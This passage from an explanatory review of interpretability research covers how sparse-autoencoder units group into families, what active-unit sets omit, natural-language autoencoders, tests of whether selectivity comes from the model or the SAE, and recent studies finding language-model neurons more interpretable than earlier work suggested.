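To interpret such units, researchers need to know which ones belong together, and the similarity of their directions is a poor guide to this. Bhalla and colleagues took three units each for colours, days and temperatures and compared several ways of grouping them. Cosine similarity between directions did not separate the three families. Two measures based on when units fire worked best. One was the probability that a unit is active given that another is. The other came from the Ising model, a statistical model from physics that estimates the direct link between two units after accounting for how often each fires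 and the influence of the other units.

The Ising model allows negative links, which are useful because units for distant stretches of a curve rarely fire together. Clarke and colleagues' method detects only units that are active together, so it probably grouped the seven days only because the hub fires with each of them. When Bhalla and colleagues applied the Ising model to a whole SAE, they also found a family of units they had not been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text.

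Tiling may explain some of the differences between SAEs trained from different random seeds. Many sets of arcs cover a circle equally well, so two SAEs can represent the same curve with different units, as Bhalla and colleagues point out.

The number of units can greatly exceed the number of concepts. In Michaud and colleagues' model, the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n units is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the benefit of adding another unit to a common manifold shrinks more slowly than the frequency of the next concept without a unit. The SAE with the lowest loss then has most of its units on the manifold. In a simulation with a single such manifold, an SAE with 100 million units found only 3 million concepts.

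Nobody knows whether this happens in real SAEs, because it depends on how often concepts occur and what shapes the manifolds have inside language models. One result suggests it may not. When the points in Michaud and colleagues' artificial data also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs did not tile the manifold, and adding units soon stopped reducing the loss.

### What the active set leaves out

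The set of active units shows which concepts are present but not how they relate. In the earlier example with shapes and colours, each input showed one object. If inputs can show two objects, an SAE with one unit for each shape and each colour has the same four units active for a blue square with a red circle as for a red square with a blue circle. Similarly, units for "dog", "man" and "biting" do not indicate who bit whom.

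An SAE can represent a relation only if it has a unit for the combination, such as "blue square". For example, the addition unit in Claude 3 Sonnet fires when a particular name refers to addition. But no SAE could have a separate unit for every combination of concepts.

The active set also omits how strongly each unit fires. If ten units cover a curve in order, and either one unit or two neighbours are active at a time, they can form only 19 active sets. This is too few to distinguish the 150 character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the exact position depends on the relative strength of the active units. Similarly, "many of" and "almost all of" can activate the same units at different strengths. Strength can also indicate how reliable an activation is, as it did for the Arabic-script unit.

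Ignoring how strongly units fire can make some pairs look more important than they are. Costa and Tolooshams point out that two units that often fire together weakly can have the same average interaction as two that rarely fire together but do so strongly. Counting only how often units fire together would give the first pair far more weight.

The set of active units may leave out some of what the activation vector contains. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active units per token on average and explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activation vectors, so up to 35 percent of the variance was in the reconstruction error. The share of meaning that was missing may differ from this, because variance measures the size of a component and not its importance.

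London's boroughs provided more direct evidence that SAEs miss some concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs, but researchers found units for only about 60 percent of them in an SAE with 34 million units. Rare concepts were the most likely to lack a unit. An SAE typically had a better than even chance of including a concept if the concept's frequency was at least about 1 divided by the number of live units. By this estimate, an SAE would need about a billion live units to have that chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

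Finding no active unit for a concept is weak evidence that the model is not representing it. A concept can be represented without a unit of its own. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of New York City, which units for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could identify together. Absorption can also keep a concept's unit inactive while the concept is present.

### Describing an activation vector in sentences

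Another approach describes an activation in prose instead of listing its active units. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two modified copies of a language model. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The researchers first train both on text summaries, then train them together to reduce the reconstruction error. The vectors rebuilt from the resulting descriptions explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the original activations.

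Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activation vectors in sentences because tools such as SAEs "don't speak for themselves". Someone still has to work out what each SAE unit means. An SAE can also describe a vector only as a weighted sum of directions from a fixed dictionary, whereas sentences can express relations too. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, the description of the model's activation vector indicated that the next line would probably end with "rabbit".

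The training objective does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, and the reconstruction became only slightly worse. This suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Many details in the descriptions are still wrong. One description, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about general themes were more often correct than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

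SAE units can help check such descriptions. In one test, a deliberately faulty tool returned 492 for a sum, but Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had calculated the answer before it used the tool, and units for numbers ending in 91 were indeed active while it was still processing the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE units and written descriptions generally agreed, but the agreement was hard to measure because the descriptions were often more specific than any unit's concept.

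## Whether the selectivity comes from the language model

An SAE unit may fire almost only on Arabic script for any of three reasons. The language model may represent Arabic script and use that representation to choose the next token. The model may only be passing on a pattern in the text, since Arabic characters are distinctive before any layer processes them. Or the SAE may have created the category itself, because its training rewards any division of the activation vectors that needs few active units. More than one reason can apply to the same unit, but researchers can test them separately by changing the unit's activation, the language model's weights or the SAE's weights.

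### Switching the Arabic-script unit off and on

SAE training uses only activation vectors, not the model's predictions, so if a unit has a sensible effect on those predictions, that is independent evidence that the model uses it.

Bricken and colleagues first calculated which tokens the Arabic-script unit should make more likely. In a one-layer model, only a few nearly linear steps follow the MLP block, so multiplying the unit's direction by the model's output weights gives a score for each possible next token. Most scores were close to zero, but a small group of tokens scored far higher. These seemed to be Arabic characters or parts of Arabic characters.

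Such a calculation can overstate a unit's importance, because the effect may be too small to matter or the unit may be active only where other units already rule those tokens out. The researchers therefore ran the model on real text, subtracted the unit's contribution at the MLP layer and ran the rest of the model. Without the unit, the model predicted Arabic tokens less well. The only tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. Removing the unit had a larger effect where the unit had been more active.

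They also held the unit at its highest observed activation while the model continued a prompt containing the numbers from 1 to 10, which have an obvious continuation. The model's continuations shifted towards Arabic script, as expected from the unit's label.

The researchers repeated the analysis on a second transformer, trained on the same data from a different random start, with its own SAE. The most similar unit in the second SAE also responded to Arabic script. Its activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original unit across 41 million tokens, and removing it had similar effects. The category is therefore probably not an accident of training one SAE. But both models learned from the same text, so their agreement doesn't show whether the selectivity comes from the models or from the text. The evidence that the model uses the unit comes from experiments that switch it off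 and on.

### What units do to the rest of the model

Nobody can examine millions of units this closely. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) propose a way to find out what a unit does that takes less work and needs no text. They multiply the unit's template by the model's input token vectors to find the tokens that tend to switch the unit on, and multiply its direction by the output weights to find the tokens it makes more likely.

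A unit counts as semantic here if its ten top tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors in the model, and if it mainly affects a few tokens. One such unit in Gemma 2 9B makes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and related words more likely. When units were judged by the tokens they make more likely, an average of 24 percent per layer were semantic in Gemma 2 2B, and 26 percent in Gemma 2 9B.

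These percentages depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, so they do not measure how many units are meaningful. A unit for neuroscience might respond most strongly to words with very different spellings and fail the test.

The pattern across layers is more informative. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, many units responded to a coherent set of input tokens, but almost none promoted a coherent set of output tokens. In the last layer, more than half did. We would expect this if early layers process the input and late layers prepare the prediction. In Gemma 2, which uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, the input and output tests gave similar results.

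To check that semantic units affect the model, Liu and Deng set 100 of them per layer to zero, one at a time. They compared each with a non-semantic unit from the same layer that was active on the same token and had a direction of the same length. The semantic unit had the larger effect on the score of its top token in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change in that score was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic units and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. Some of this difference follows directly from the selection of semantic units, whose directions line up with the output weights of their top token. But the experiment shows that later layers do not cancel the effect.

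Other units mainly affect attention. An attention block compares a query from one token with keys from other tokens, and the matches determine which tokens it moves information from. Liu and Deng calculated which units would make a token's query focus on a few targets, and which would make a token attract attention from later ones. Setting such a unit to zero changed the relevant attention more than zeroing a comparison unit did, by a typical ratio of between 43 and 2,161 for queries and between 9 and 37 for keys. A label based only on the texts that activate such a unit would not describe this role.

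The number of attention units also rose and fell every two layers in Gemma 2, whose layers alternate between short-range and full attention, but not in Llama. Text alone could not produce this pattern, but it might come from the attention blocks' weights, which are part of the calculation, rather than from what the SAE learned.

### Sparse autoencoders for untrained models

If selectivity comes from what a language model has learned, an SAE for an untrained model should have few selective units. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, comparing five versions of each Pythia model they studied. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the table, embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

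| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random, with the same average size and spread as the learned ones |
| Fully randomised | Random, but fixed for each token | Random, with the same average size and spread as the learned ones |
| Before training | The model's original random values | The model's original random values |
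| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Learned |

The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of each version, with k = 32. Each SAE had 64 times as many units as the activation vector has entries. They drew 100 units at random from each SAE, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each unit from examples. They then gave the same model texts with some tokens marked, and it judged from the description whether those tokens activated the unit.

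For the largest Pythia model, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores, while the noise control scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality was broadly similar for the two versions. In the smallest models, the trained version scored clearly higher than the randomised one. This may explain why Bricken and colleagues found that scores of this kind distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing models, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that language differs from chess because its meaningful concepts, such as particular words, are already rare in the input.

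A random network can have describable units because it does not destroy the structure of its input. Suppose an input vector is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists their strengths. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the strengths are the same and just as sparse, so an SAE may be able to recover them even though the network has learned nothing. In the noise control, a token has no stable vector, so there is no such structure to recover. Experiments with small random networks also suggested that their nonlinear layers can make data somewhat sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

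The units in the trained and randomised models differed more than their scores did. In the fully randomised model, one unit fired on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A unit in the trained model fired on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. The researchers measured this difference by calculating how widely each unit's activation was spread across different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, but in randomised models it was usually smaller and did not grow with depth. Only the trained models had units that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

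The text can therefore explain a unit that detects one word or fragment, and such units are common. It explains the Arabic-script unit less well, because two Arabic tokens with random embeddings start out no more alike than any other two tokens. Random attention may still mix in some information about their neighbours. The Golden Gate Bridge unit, which fires on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on images of it, is even harder to explain unless the language model has learned from its training.

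Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average interpretability score cannot show that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more, and they tested only one family of models on one collection of text.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse. They kept the trained language model and restricted what the SAE could learn, in three ways:

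- **Frozen decoder.** Each unit's direction stays at its random starting value, but its template can change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can change, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder.** Each template stays random, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and directions.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their main tests on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 73,728 units. They highlight these scores for the restricted and the fully trained SAEs.

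| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few units | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen SAEs still have considerable freedom, but they can't learn arbitrary directions. Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have 2,304 entries. If 73,728 random directions are spread evenly, the one closest to a given concept will typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with it. Training could raise this to at most about 0.67 within the limit.

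The language model still contributes to the selectivity in these results. A trained model gives similar texts similar vectors, and that similarity makes the units describable. With a frozen decoder, a unit can learn a template that matches Arabic text even though the direction it adds is random. With a frozen encoder, a unit with a high threshold fires only on the vectors that best match its random template, and those vectors may well have something in common.

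The results show that a unit can be describable even if the model does not use its direction. They also weaken the evidence from successful edits, since the restricted SAEs edited facts just as well. The evidence for the Arabic-script unit is more specific, because a random direction would be very unlikely to raise the scores of Arabic characters and hardly any others.

In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial vectors with 100 entries, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When all directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions (BatchTopK found three). The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent. When some directions were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other designs 7 to 9 percent, mainly the most common ones.

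The task was hard because, by the compressed-sensing estimate of k·log(d/k), recovering 20 active directions out of 3,200 takes about 100 dimensions, and these vectors had no more than that. But TopK's success in the first setting shows that the vectors contained enough information to recover the directions. The other designs found different directions that reconstructed the vectors reasonably well.

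### Whether sparsity alone makes neurons selective

If SAE units are selective because few are active at once, training a language model with few active neurons might make its neurons selective too. Bricken and colleagues tried this, and in the extreme case they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition. The neurons were still hard to interpret.

The earlier example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common concepts, A, B, C and D, shows why. The model's loss is the cross-entropy, which is ln n when the model has to guess among n equally likely tokens. This loss was lower when the neuron fired on two concepts than when it fired on one.

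An SAE has a different task. Suppose it has one on-off unit and must rebuild four vectors, A, B, C and D, which have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The best it can do is output one average for the vectors that activate the unit and another for the rest. If the unit separates A from the other three, the average of B, C and D has a squared error of 2/3 for each of them. If it splits the vectors into two pairs, the average of each pair has a squared error of 1/2 for each vector in it.

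| The neuron or unit fires on | Average cross-entropy | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A | ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | ¾ × 2/3 = 0.50 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.50 |

A group of n such vectors has a total squared error of n − 1, so the errors add up to 2 however the four vectors are divided into two groups. The total cross-entropy of a group is n ln n, which grows faster as the group gets larger, so two groups of two have a lower total than a group of one and a group of three.

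Small changes break the tie in favour of the selective unit. If A makes up 30 percent of cases and the others are equally common, the squared error is 0.47 for a unit that fires on A and 0.50 for one that fires on A and B. The cross-entropy is still lower for the mixed neuron, at 0.69 compared with 0.77 for the selective one. A sparsity penalty also favours the selective SAE unit, because that unit fires half as often.

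Limiting activity is therefore not enough to make a neuron selective, because the loss also matters. Bricken and colleagues expect the loss to make language models in general favour mixed neurons. But a real model has many neurons active at once, and together they can identify a concept that no single one could. The example shows that a mixed neuron can be the best option, but it does not show how often real models use one.

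### Neurons in newer models

In late 2026, several studies reported that neurons in current language models are much easier to interpret than those in 2023 models. Neurons in these current models can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. In early audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

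Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to a process he calls recursive generalisation. As a neuron develops during training, it extends from what it already detects to something related, then from there to something else. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". To anyone who saw only the finished neuron, its concepts might seem unrelated. Under superposition, by contrast, concepts share a neuron because they rarely occur together, and they need not be related.

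He also re-examined InceptionV1, the image model that supplied some of the best-known mixed neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of them were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as all cars, rather than for unrelated things. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons need not produce arbitrary mixtures, at least in image models.

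*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model has many separate MLP blocks (the experts), and a router sends each token to a few of them. Keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and setting the other 92.2 percent to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent.

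They then traced which other neurons drive each neuron and which use its output, and grouped its activations by role into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is easy because random text rarely contains anything close to the neuron's concept. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

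A neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, just as an SAE unit adds its direction, scaled by its activation, to the reconstruction. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore interpret neurons by what they add. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have little in common, but their answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases.

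For some purposes, neurons may be as useful as SAE units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that tracing how a model produces an output takes about as few neurons as SAE units. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

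### Why the 2023 and 2026 findings differ

Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, while another study found that 90 percent of poles have one main function. Much of the difference comes from what each study counted.

| Study | Model | Activations considered | Question about each neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One layer, 512 neurons | The whole range, in equal intervals | Do the examples and effects fit one interpretation? |
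| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | No single cut-off for weak activations | Does each pole have one main job, apart from related offshoots? |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Mainly the strongest | Does it have few roles in the model's computation? |
| Shone and Dunlap | Open models, including Llama 3.1 8B | Sampled cases | Does it add two unrelated concepts at once? |

The models differ enormously in size, and a one-layer model with 512 neurons has far fewer neurons available for each concept. Tools have also improved. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have unrelated functions when a tool analyzed only the preceding text. Researchers then noticed that it often fired when the next word was "boat".

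The definitions matter at least as much. The "John" neuron responds to a mixture of computer security and the Bible, but its output has one meaning. A neuron could respond to citations, dialogue and Korean text and still pass Shone and Dunlap's test if it added one recognisable concept each time. Counting poles separately also means that a neuron with two unrelated functions counts as two selective poles if the functions have opposite signs. Cammarata treats the 90 percent as a rough guide because it changes with the cut-off and with what counts as one thing.

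The treatment of weak activations is a more serious difference. Mixed neurons can look selective if researchers read only their strongest examples, as Bricken and colleagues warned. The removal experiment by Tigges and colleagues is a good answer to this, since activations that barely affect the loss may not need an explanation. But a small average rise in loss can hide large effects on rare kinds of text, and the size of the rise depends on the model.

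*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, LessWrong, 2026) repeated the removal experiment on 23 models and measured how many neurons each had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 percent of its neurons on each token, and the largest needed 21.5 percent. The largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed more of them, about 286,000 compared with about 14,000.

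The 92.2 percent figure also leaves out the shared expert, an MLP block that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues left intact. If its neurons are counted, their method keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12 percent. Most of the neurons can be removed in either case, but a token still depends on many more neurons than a typical SAE has active units.

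Some of the selectivity may also come from the router. A neuron in an expert receives only the tokens the router sends to that expert, so it can look selective because its inputs are already similar. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means clustering instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. No one has yet run this test on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

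Researchers still disagree about why concepts share a neuron. Recursive generalisation predicts a chain of related steps between the concepts, whereas superposition allows arbitrary pairs. Examining a neuron only after training provides poor evidence for either, because a determined reader can find some link between almost any two concepts. Watching the neuron during training is a better test, and Cammarata reports that he has found these chains wherever he has looked. Independent raters have not yet confirmed this, though inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90 percent estimate.

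Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition may exist elsewhere in the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. She doesn't expect it among the neurons because she thinks interference would cause too much noise there. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, so selective neurons would not by themselves be evidence against the overlapping directions those SAEs look for.
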